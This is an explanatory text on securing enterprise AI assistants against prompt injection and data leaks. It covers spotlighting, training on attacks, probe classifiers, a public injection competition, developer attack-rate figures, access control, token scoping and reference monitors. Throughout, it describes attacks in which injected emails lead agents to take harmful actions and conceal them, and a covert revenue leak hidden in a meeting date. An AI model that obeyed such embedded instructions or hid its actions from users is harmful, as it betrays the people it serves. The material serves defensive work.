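**Marking untrusted text.** Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a way to isolate untrusted input. In one version, the software inserts an unusual character between the words of every incoming document, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. An attacker cannot remove the marks, because the software adds them after the document arrives. The company can therefore trust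 the marks, but the model may still follow instructions in the marked text.

Developers can also train a model to respect such a separation. Meta trained SecAlign 70B to prefer answers that ignore instructions in the data part of its input. Dziemian and colleagues included it in a public attack competition, where the models with downloadable weights, SecAlign among them, were generally easier to attack than the Claude and GPT models.

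**Training on attacks.** Language models, like image classifiers, can be trained on attacks, but an automated attacker generates them instead of projected gradient descent. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a model trained to attack other models through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. OpenAI then used this kind of attacker to train Astra to resist malicious instructions and still finish legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, the share of indirect attacks that a model withstood rose from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so successful attacks fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480.

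As with images, the protection depends on which attacks the training attacker finds. OpenAI's figures also come from a test attacker of the same family as the training attacker, so they are weaker evidence of protection against people who use different methods.

A separate classifier can examine incoming text before the model acts on it. Anthropic runs such classifiers, which it calls probes, on the results that tools return. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of the probes against Shade, an automated attacker from the AI security company Gray Swan, which had 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios. When Shade attacked the older Opus 4.8, running without a reasoning phase, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 17.44% to 4.11%. Shade still succeeded at least once in 26 of the 40 scenarios with the probes, down from 38 without them.

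False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. Suppose the company receives 1,000 emails a day and one of them contains an attack. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails would raise about eleven alarms a day, and at most one would be real. If Ben has to check each one, he'll soon stop looking closely.

Anthropic's strongest setting, auto mode, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both, because the probes act on incoming text and the classifier acts on outgoing actions. If each missed one attack in twenty and their misses were unrelated, only one in 400 would get through. But the misses may well be related, since a request that looks like routine business could get past both.

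**User confirmation.** The assistant can ask Ana before it sends a message or spends money. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that lists when to pause, and it tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful outcome in 18.8% of these tests without the policy and 8.0% with it. For unauthorised payments alone, the rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra improved much less, from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks did not improve. The tests cover careless behaviour in general, so they are only indirect evidence about injection.

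In this design, the model decides when to ask Ana for approval. A model that is already following an attacker's instructions may not ask, or may describe the action in a misleading way. Software outside the model can require her approval and show her the actual recipient and text. Ana still has to read them, and after thirty harmless requests she may approve the next one without looking.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

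The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues is the best public measurement of how models behave when many people attack them. Gray Swan organised it with government institutes in Britain and the United States and with several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved business tools, 15 involved programming agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer screen.

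Each scenario had a harmless user request, one place for the attacker's text and one harmful action. In an example close to Ana's case, a user asks for urgent emails and the attacker controls a marketing email. The attacker has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Dziemian and colleagues also required the attack to stay hidden, because users normally read only the final answer and few will search a long log of tool calls for something odd. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the final answer concealed it. Seven scenarios had no check on the answer.

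Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from a trial round. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with business tools (4.82% of attempts), followed by screen-operating agents (3.13%) and programming agents (2.51%).

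The concealment rule lowers these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the rules for its final answer in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met them in only about 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of all attempts, four times its headline rate. An email that redirects Ana's salary does damage even if the assistant mentions the message afterwards.

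The rates also count every attempt, including rough drafts, and finished attacks succeed more often. The organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, and these worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on the open-weight Qwen3 VL. The few attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the replayed attacks that came from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. As with altered pictures, an attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it on others, and it helps to start with the model that is hardest to attack.

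One participant used a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It worked because injected text can be made to look like a privileged instruction, which is the weak point of the instruction hierarchy.

Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants had more information than most real attackers. They could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew which action to aim for. Attacks were also easier because the organisers had asked developers to switch off their filters and most models ran without a reasoning phase. But successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so the attackers had not run out of ideas, and a longer contest with larger prizes might have produced better attacks. A few skilled people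 found many of the successful attacks, and each attack was tried only once per model. The rates are therefore better for comparing the 13 models than for predicting how often a deployed assistant will fail. Developers have since released successors to most of those models.

### What developers report

Anthropic's card has the most detailed recent figures. One of its tests runs attacks from professional testers against agents that use a web browser, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. The figures below are for models with a reasoning phase.

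| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached | Successful attempts, auto mode | Environments breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that the zero success rate depends on auto mode. Even with no successes in 1,290 independent attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 0.2% at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is greater here because attempts in the same environment resemble each other. Anthropic does not report whether the testers could adapt their attacks to auto mode, as an attacker with their own account could.

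Anthropic and OpenAI also publish results on collections of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. They report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$, the chance of a success within $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Actual success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which a single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others, so an average does not describe any one deployment well.

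In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its own public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's best and worst results for injection. The table combines these results with the developers' figures.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Set of attacks | Source |
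|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 1,810 attacks | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 1,810 attacks | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Tracker | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Tracker | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results because OpenAI used a larger collection with newer attacks. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore don't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack. The safeguards also differed. Anthropic tested its own models without extra protection and other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on.

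Different tests can even rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, three versions of GPT-5.6. In Anthropic's comparison, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time on Sol, the lowest rate of the three, and 43.9% on Luna, the highest.

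Some developers published little to compare. According to a mid-2026 VentureBeat overview, Google had released no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and OpenAI had given a single score for GPT-5.5 with no figures for repeated attempts. The tracker makes comparison easier because one organisation runs the same tests on everyone's models.

Results can also vary among one company's current models. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's October 2026 tests, and Astra withstood 99.79%. The company's assistant would fail about fourteen times as often in that test on Sol as on Astra.

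### Whether better models can solve the problem

Optimists can point to how fast the success rate in the browser test without safeguards has fallen, from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5, which Anthropic released about two months later. OpenAI's automated attackers also improve with its models, so training on attacks can scale. A competent secretary who finds "transfer the money today" in a stranger's email doesn't need a formal grammar to know that it isn't an order from her employer, and a model might learn the same judgement.

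Greater capability alone does not give a model that judgement. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack rates with scores on a hard science test and found only a weak relationship, which could have been chance. A model's developer mattered more than its capability. In Anthropic's browser test, the more capable Mythos 5 did far worse without safeguards than Sonnet 5. Training for resistance evidently works, but developers have to do it deliberately. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists the tracker's result for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as 64.7%, so some recent models remain easy to attack.

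Sceptics doubt that training can ever guarantee protection against hidden instructions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that current models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said in December 2025 that some attacks on AI browsers, including its own ChatGPT Atlas, would probably persist. Because some attack templates worked across many models, Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers also need defences in the surrounding system. Low measured rates of successful attack have also misled people before. In 2025, researchers broke twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. iAfrica reports a warning from Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

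Much of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. One standard is that attacks become too rare and expensive for most criminals, which is plausible given the recent figures, at least for the best-protected models. A stricter standard is a guarantee that a given email cannot steer the assistant, like the guarantee from a prepared database query that a name cannot run as a command. Better training does not provide that guarantee, because a trained tendency can always have exceptions that nobody has found.

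Those exceptions may also be concentrated in particular setups. Shade attacked Opus 5, running with a reasoning phase and no extra safeguards, in 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer screen. Only 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, but all of the roughly fifteen successes came in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. A company whose setup resembled that scenario would face a much higher risk than the average suggests, and every employee's assistant would be exposed at once because they all run the same model. The company cannot know in advance whether its setup is the weak one, but it can limit what an email to Ana could achieve if it is.

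## Who may use the system and which data they may see

The damage an email to Ana can do depends on what her assistant can access on her behalf. Companies control this with two checks. Authentication establishes who is asking, for example when Ana enters her password and a code from her phone. Authorization determines what that person may do. Ana and Ben both pass authentication every morning, but only Ben is authorized to open other people's pay records.

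Least privilege means giving each user or program only the permissions its task needs. The assistant usually needs fewer permissions than its user has. Ana may message anyone in the company, but an assistant that summarises her inbox only needs to read it. If the assistant had only had read access, the newsletter with the white paragraph could still have spoiled her summary, but it could not have made the assistant send Ben a request in her name.

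### Permissions by role and by attribute

*ARBITER* (2025) describes role-based access control as the traditional method in companies. An administrator gives each user a role, and the role determines which documents the user can open. Ben's role is "personnel manager" and Ana's is "employee". If Ben moves to sales, the administrator changes his role instead of editing thousands of records.

With roles alone, a company would need a separate role for every employee to enforce a rule such as "employees may see their own record". Attribute-based access control compares properties of the user with properties of the document, so a single rule can permit access whenever the employee number on the record matches the user's. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes such a system in OGX, an open-source platform for running agents. By default, the system permits access only if the user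 owns the document or the user's roles, teams and projects match those attached to it. Attribute-based rules multiply as the number of roles and document types grows, and a long list of rules is hard to check for mistakes.

### One question from two people

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask the assistant, "What does my colleague Carla earn?"

| Stage | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The software confirms her identity and looks up her role, employee | The software confirms his identity and looks up his role, personnel manager |
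| Permission check | She may search only her own pay record | He may search all pay records |
| Filtered search | The search skips Carla's record and finds nothing relevant | The search finds Carla's record |
| Answer | The model replies that it has no information on Carla's pay | The model replies with the figure |
| Log | The software notes the question and the empty result | The software notes that Ben's search opened Carla's record |

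Here the model writes an answer from the text it receives and does not decide permissions. For Ana, that text contains nothing about Carla. However, if the assistant told Ana that she may not open a record, it would confirm that the record exists. This is harmless for a pay record, since every employee has one, but not for a disciplinary file. A careful developer therefore uses the same reply for a forbidden document and a missing one.

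### Why the check must come before the model

A search program ranks documents by how well they match the question, and Carla's pay record is the best match no matter who asks. Arceo and Narsing therefore add a condition to the search. For a user $u$ and a question $q$, it may return only the documents

$$\{d \in D : \mathrm{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \;\wedge\; P(u,d) = \text{permit}\}$$

where $D$ is the whole collection, $\theta$ is the minimum relevance and $P$ is the permission rule.

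A test of the permission rule used 300 artificial documents belonging to three departments, and 300 questions in which a member of one department asked about another's documents. The rule cut the share of questions that brought back at least one forbidden passage from 98–100% to zero. In another 90 questions containing prompt injections, such as false claims to a higher role, it cut the share that retrieved another department's data from 62% or 80%, depending on the set-up, to zero. An injection can change what the model searches for, but the search software applies the same permissions to every search. The check added about 19 milliseconds to answers that took several seconds.

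The test was small, and its zero result follows largely from the design, since a correct filter cannot return forbidden documents. The test shows that developers can build the filter with little effort, but not how often real companies attach the wrong permissions to their documents.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three places for the check:

- **Separate stores.** Each group of readers has its own collection. This gives strong protection for the most sensitive documents, but the company has to keep duplicates, and the number of collections grows quickly.
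- **Labels in the search.** Every passage carries its permissions, and the search considers only passages that the user may see. When a policy changes, the company may have to rewrite a great many labels.
- **Filtering afterwards.** The search covers everything, and the software then deletes what the user may not see. This is the easiest to build and the weakest, because the forbidden passage has already left the store and only one filter keeps it from the model.

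Filtering afterwards can also make the search useless. If Ana asks how pay works and the 25 best matches are all other people's records, the filter removes all 25 and she doesn't get her own. Arceo and Narsing measured this with software that fetched five times as many passages as it needed. It found all the passages it should have in a collection of 100, but only 0.2% of them in a collection of 50,000.

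A document can also mix permitted and forbidden material. Ana may be allowed to read a project memo, for example, but not its one line on Carla's bonus. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, describes newer systems that filter individual items within a document and check permissions again just before the text enters the model's context.

All these methods rely on accurate labels. Some developers instead use a model to judge what a user should see, but *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, found such filters much less dependable than fixed permission checks. Recall, the share of relevant cases caught, fell to 74.35% for one type of confidentiality filter when users did not name the project they were asking about.

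### Asking the model to keep a secret

A developer could skip the filter, put every pay record into the context and write in the system prompt that the assistant must reveal pay only to personnel managers. This does not control access, because the forbidden text has already reached a program that can output it. The only remaining protection is the model's learned tendency to follow the instruction. Ana might get around it by claiming to be a manager, asking for a ranking instead of figures, or repeating her question.

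In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such instructions work in a medical records system with four jobs and four permission levels for each job. They gave two small models contexts that included restricted details. The leak rate is the share of test questions where the answer disclosed something beyond the user's permission level.

| Method | Leak rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Leak rate, Qwen2.5 7B | Leak rate under attack, Llama |
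|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% | Not reported |
| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% | 14.0% |
| ControlNet, an earlier method | 1.0% | 17.7% | 7.8% |
| PERMIT, best version | 0.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Both models are small and old, and current models follow instructions far better. But even if Astra's 99.99% success rate on conflicting instructions also applied to protecting secrets in the context, a company whose staff asked 20,000 questions a day would still have about two leaks a day.

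PERMIT changes the model's hidden states, the vectors that represent tokens inside it. Sun and colleagues found that different permission levels shift these vectors in consistent directions. In Qwen, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation in the shifts. The method therefore picks out a few such directions, adjusts the vector along them for the user's permission level and leaves the rest mostly alone:

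$$h' = h + \alpha R^{\top}(Wz + b - z), \qquad z = Rh$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $R$ extracts the chosen directions, $W$ and $b$ are learned separately for each permission level, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Too little strength lets restricted information leak, and too much also suppresses information the user is allowed to see.

Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for PERMIT and recommend using it alongside ordinary access control. PERMIT must receive the user's permission level from outside, so the login and the permission check are still necessary. Members of the same group had earlier steered a model's hidden states without fine-tuning. Their paper, *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reported up to 86.5% fewer permission violations, so more than one in eight remained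 even in the best case.

Models trained to judge whether a user's role permits a request have a similar weakness. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), the best models rejected almost all clearly unauthorized roles but averaged only about 70% accuracy on subtle mismatches. Most of a company's hardest cases are subtle, such as a payroll clerk who may see salaries but not the reasons for a pay cut. These methods are useful for tailoring answers from documents the user may already open, but they are too unreliable to be the only barrier against unauthorized access.

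### Models fine-tuned on restricted records

Once a model has been fine-tuned on data, a filter can no longer withhold that data from particular users. If the company fine-tunes a model on its personnel files so that it writes better letters for Ben, the information spreads through the weights, and there is no separate passage to filter out when Ana uses the same model. The model might paraphrase a confidential pay policy to her even if she isn't trying to extract it.

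*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore et al., 2025) argues that existing defences do not solve this. A program that scans answers for salary figures cannot detect whether a sentence draws on a document Ana is not allowed to read. Differential privacy protects single records, but a pay policy may appear in hundreds of related records, and protecting them all together would make the model nearly useless.

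They instead propose a strict rule: a user may have the fine-tuned model only if the user may read every document in its fine-tuning data. The company must therefore find a group of people and a set of documents that everyone in the group may read. Suppose all 1,000 employees may read 200 documents, and only the five in personnel may read another 3,000. The company could fine-tune one model on the 200 open documents for all employees, or one on all 3,200 for the five in personnel.

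Finding the best combination is computationally hard, so Bhatt and colleagues try each existing access list as a candidate group and choose the one with the most pairs of person and document. In this example, they would choose the model for all employees, which has 200,000 pairs, over the personnel model, which has 16,000, although Ben's department would benefit more from the personnel model. They suggest that a future version could give more weight to important users or documents. Microsoft uses an early version of the method in Copilot Tuning, its service for fine-tuning models on a customer's own data.

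The rule follows from the permissions, so it does not depend on how cleverly Ana asks. But it leaves each model with less training data. *DOMBA* (2024) found that training a separate model for each access level can make the models much less useful, because one department's emails may be too few to teach a model how the organisation writes.

### The confused deputy

The assistant can become a confused deputy in two ways, and they need different remedies.

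The simpler way, which is a design mistake, is to create one account for the assistant and, because the assistant serves everybody, let that account read all personnel records. When Ana asks about Carla's pay, the database receives a request from the assistant and permits it. Ana has bypassed the permission check without any attack. Arceo and Narsing list this among the common weaknesses of agents, which often call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's. The company can fix this by sending Ana's identity with the request, so the database checks what Ana may see.

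That remedy does not help when the stranger's email steers Ben's assistant, because the request carries Ben's identity. Bhatt and colleagues describe a version of this attack that even a careful reader would miss. A hidden instruction tells the assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose a meeting on the matching day of the month. The user sees a draft suggesting 7 May, approves it and so tells the sender that the revenue is $7 million.

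The proposed solution is to check the permissions of everyone in the exchange, including the recipients, before any document enters the context. When Ben's assistant drafts a reply to a stranger, it may use only documents that both Ben and the stranger may read, which excludes all personnel records. If Ben writes to Carla about her pay, the assistant may use her record because both may see it. If a recipient lacks permission, the assistant must either leave the document out or ask Ben for explicit consent. As with other confirmations, Ben may stop reading these requests if they are frequent.

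The recipient check protects only confidentiality. The message that asked Ben to pay Ana's salary into a new account disclosed only information he was entitled to see, so it would have passed the check.

### Identities for agents

If the assistant logs in with Ben's password, no other system can tell the two apart, and Ben cannot give it fewer permissions than he has. The usual alternative is a token, a piece of data that a server accepts as proof of permission. Ben logs in himself and approves a limited list of permissions, and the assistant receives a token that covers only those.

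The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools, uses tokens in this way. Its rules for them, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), build on OAuth 2.1, a standard for delegated access on the web. For the company's records search, the exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. The assistant contacts the records server without a token. The server rejects the request and names the permissions it requires, such as reading files.
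2. The assistant sends Ben's browser to an authorization server, which may belong to the company's login system. It identifies itself and states which records server it wants to use.
3. Ben logs in and approves the request.
4. The authorization server issues a token for that records server, and the assistant attaches it to every request.
5. The records server checks that the token is valid, covers the action and was meant for it.

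The last check prevents one kind of confused deputy. Suppose someone takes over the company's calendar server and collects the tokens that assistants send there. If the records server accepted those tokens too, the intruder could read personnel files in Ben's name. The protocol therefore forbids servers from accepting tokens meant for other servers or passing them on. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, writes that many servers still omit this check.

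An attacker who steals an assistant's access token can use it just as the assistant does. Model Context Protocol (2026) names the client's storage and the server's logs as places where attackers can find tokens. Short lifetimes limit the damage, since a token that expires after ten minutes is of little use the next day. But many systems also issue a refresh token, which the assistant exchanges for new access tokens, so the company has to protect the refresh token especially well.

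The protocol has two other weaknesses. Authorization is optional, and programs that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the model take their credentials from the computer's settings instead. Permissions can also accumulate, because when a task needs more access, the assistant requests the new permissions along with its existing ones to avoid losing any. By the end of a long session, its token may cover far more than the current task needs. A company that wants to follow least privilege could start every task with a fresh token.

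The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes the July 2026 revision of these rules mainly as a refinement of established OAuth practice for agents. NIST's groundwork also predates agents. Its guidance on zero trust, which means not trusting a request just because it comes from the company's own network, calls for explicit authentication and authorization and for continuous re-evaluation. A later supplement gives programs their own identities so that one service can verify another. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attestation is All You Need* that this is necessary for agents but not enough, because a hijacked agent passes every identity check.

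Attestation of a device or program has the same limit. Trusted hardware or software signs a statement of what is running on a machine, and a server can refuse tokens from a machine whose statement looks wrong. That would expose a tampered copy of the assistant or a stolen token used on another computer. But the stranger's email does not change the assistant's software, so the statement would still be correct.

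AEGIS, a system by Li and colleagues, verifies the behaviour of AI agents on supercomputers that many research groups share. Each agent gets a signed profile listing the files, network addresses and tools its task needs and how much data it may send. Monitors in each computer's operating system record what the agent does, and a central program compares this with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, the system slows the agent down, removes its file access, suspends it, or stops it and revokes its credentials.

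AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack the researchers implemented, typically within a second, and raised no false alarms on the harmless work they tested. The profiles alone caught 75% of the attacks, and the rest required a list of known attack patterns, which a new attack might not match. A profile also cannot catch misuse that stays within the task. For example, Ana's assistant messages Ben as part of its work, so a fraudulent message to him might match its profile.

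### Access control that weighs risk

Ordinary permissions apply to each action separately. If an employee may open any pay record, an AI assistant with the same permissions can open all 1,000 in a minute without breaking a rule. In 2004, an independent group of scientists advising the US government proposed adding up the risk of successive actions and blocking further ones once the total reached a threshold. Few organisations adopted the idea, perhaps because ordinary access control worked well enough for people, who act slowly and fear the consequences of misusing their access.

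*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) places two kinds of limit on an agent. When a request arrives, a language model turns it into fixed limits, such as one permitted recipient or a maximum payment. The model also assigns the request to a category of similar past tasks, which gives the usual tools and the typical numbers of calls and tokens. An ordinary program then checks every tool call and blocks any that breaks a fixed limit or uses an unusual tool. If the agent uses more calls or tokens than 95% of past runs, the program prompts it to reconsider and then raises that limit by half.

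On the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut attack success from 38.7% of attacked runs without a defence to 16.5%, and raised the share of tasks that agents completed under attack from 65.7% to 69.1%. A stricter defence that removed tools cut attack success to 11.2%, but agents completed only 27.3% of their tasks. On the other three benchmarks, RATION lowered attack success to at most 1.4%.

Most of the protection in these results came from applying least privilege afresh to each request, and adding up risk contributed less than the name suggests. In the telecommunications part of the hardest benchmark, the fixed limits from the user's request cut attack success from 42.3% to 14.7%, and the list of usual tools cut it further to 6.4%. The thresholds for typical behaviour brought no further reduction there. On another benchmark, the thresholds lowered attack success from 5.9% to 1.4%, but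 the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%.

Du and colleagues also tuned attacks against their own system. In the telecommunications tests, two automated attackers raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 12.0% and 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks had altered the tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, both attackers' success rates fell to 1.2%. A dishonest tool supplier could alter a description, but a stranger who can only send emails could not.

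### Several customers on one system

The company may rent its assistant from a provider that also serves its competitors. The provider could run a separate copy of everything for each customer, but with 20 customers and three models that would mean 60 running models. Arceo and Narsing recommend sharing the three models and keeping each customer's data separate. A model's weights do not change during use, so one customer's documents cannot reach another through them, as long as nobody fine-tunes the shared model on customer data.

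The separation must cover everything that can enter a context, including saved conversations and stored tool results, which developers forget more easily than documents. The provider must also run the check on its own servers. If the check ran on the customer's computers, a dishonest customer could remove it and query the unfiltered search directly.

Database software can enforce the rule as part of the search itself. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) tested this in *Beyond Similarity Search* on 50,000 documents in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They reported no leaks between customers and 74% less delay for searches limited to one customer, so the safer design was also faster in this test. Arceo and Narsing note that such a design depends on the login system assigning every user to the right customer, and that it offers no protection against a dishonest administrator or an intruder who controls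 the server.

### Logs and withdrawn access

A useful log records who asked, which program acted for them, which documents the search returned, which tools the program called and who received the result. If the log showed only Ben's name, an investigator could not tell whether Ben or his assistant had sent the salary list. Anyone who can edit the log can hide a theft, so AEGIS writes its decisions to a ledger that reveals later changes. The log needs its own access rules, because a full copy of the answer Ben received contains Carla's salary.

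Logs also help find permissions that were wrong from the start. Bhatt and colleagues cite a November 2024 report that Microsoft Copilot customers had discovered it could let them read personnel documents and their chief executives' emails. An assistant can expose such files even if every check works. If someone once shared a folder of pay letters with all staff by mistake, Ana has had permission to open it ever since. She would probably never find it by browsing, but the assistant finds it as soon as she asks about pay. Companies therefore need to review old permissions before they connect an assistant to their files.

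To withdraw Ben's old access when he moves to sales, the company has to cancel his assistant's refresh tokens, stop any tasks still running in his name and update the labels in the search index. His old conversations may still contain Carla's salary, so Arceo and Narsing check permissions again at every turn. Fine-tuned models are the hardest case because, under the rule from Bhatt and colleagues, Ben loses the whole model as soon as he loses access to one document in its fine-tuning data. To give him a model he can use, the company has to train a new version without that document.

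## Rules enforced outside the model

Permissions limit what Ben's assistant may do, but a stranger's email can still trick it into misusing the permissions it has. Ben needs to read pay records and send messages, so his assistant can do both. Training makes the model less likely to follow a hidden instruction, but does not rule it out. Other defences are therefore designed on the assumption that some email will eventually fool the model, and use ordinary software outside the model to restrict what it can do when that happens.

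Telephone networks once carried control tones on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller who could imitate the tones could control the network. The industry eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an analogy for agents. Nobody can split a model's context into two channels, but every tool call passes through conventional software before it takes effect, and a developer can put the rules there.

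### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. The idea comes from a 1972 study for the US Air Force by James Anderson, who set three conditions:

- **Always invoked.** No action takes effect without passing the check. If the company's monitor covers the messaging tool, but the assistant can also run a script that sends mail, the monitor fails this condition.
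- **Tamperproof.** The program under supervision cannot change the monitor or its policy. If the policy is in a settings file that the assistant can edit, an email could get the assistant to edit it.
- **Small enough to verify.** People can examine the monitor thoroughly enough to trust it. A few hundred lines of code may meet this condition, but a language model does not.

The last condition rules out the popular shortcut of having a second language model judge whether each action looks safe. Such a model may catch many attacks, but an attacker can try to fool it with the same kind of text that fooled the assistant.

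The permission check on the company's records is already a reference monitor. It establishes whether Ben may open Carla's file, but it would need more information to establish whether Ben or a stranger's email caused the request.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", gave users a simple warning. As Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has three things at once:

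- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker may have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world

Ben's assistant has all three, since it reads pay records, reads mail from strangers and sends messages. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, also relied on all three. Willison cites another case from 2025, in which a single connector for the programming site GitHub provided all three. It could read public problem reports that anyone can write, open a company's private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

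The third ingredient is hard to remove completely. EchoLeak sent data out by loading an image, and a link the user clicks can do the same. Willison writes that vendors usually fix such attacks by closing the particular route the data took. Vendors can't do that for customers who connect tools from several suppliers themselves, and he advises those customers to avoid combining all three ingredients.

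The company could follow this advice by giving Ben two assistants, one that reads outside mail and one that searches records. That would stop the theft of a salary list, but not the newsletter that made Ana's assistant ask Ben for a change of bank account. That attack used no private data and sent nothing outside the company. Separate assistants would also be a nuisance whenever Ben had to answer an outside email about someone's leave. With labels, the software can wait to restrict the assistant until it has read something risky.

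### Labels for trust and secrecy

In 1977 Kenneth Biba of MITRE published two rules for protecting integrity. In the version that suits agents, a program that reads data less trustworthy than itself drops to that data's trust level, and no program may change anything above its own level. Once Ana's assistant has read a stranger's email, it has no more authority than the stranger, so it may not send messages in Ana's name.

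FIDES, a system from Microsoft, applies the same idea to language models, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe. The software attaches a label to every piece of data. One part of the label records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. When the assistant combines two pieces, the software combines their labels:

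$$T = T_1 \wedge T_2, \qquad R = R_1 \cap R_2$$

Here $T$ is true if the data is trusted, and $R$ is the set of permitted readers. Combined data counts as trusted only if both pieces are, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a memo, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read a spreadsheet, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

The monitor then applies two rules to each tool call:

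- **Trust rule.** A consequential action, such as sending a message, may go ahead only if the session is trusted.
- **Reader rule.** Information may go only to people in $R$.

Suppose the hidden paragraph in Ana's newsletter contains instructions for the assistant to find her pay record and send it to the stranger. The company has labelled all outside mail as untrusted. For simplicity, assume it has also labelled that mail as readable by anyone.

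| Step | Session trusted? | Who may read its contents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks what came in overnight | Yes | Anyone | No check needed |
| The software adds the newsletter to the context | No | Anyone | Reading mail is allowed |
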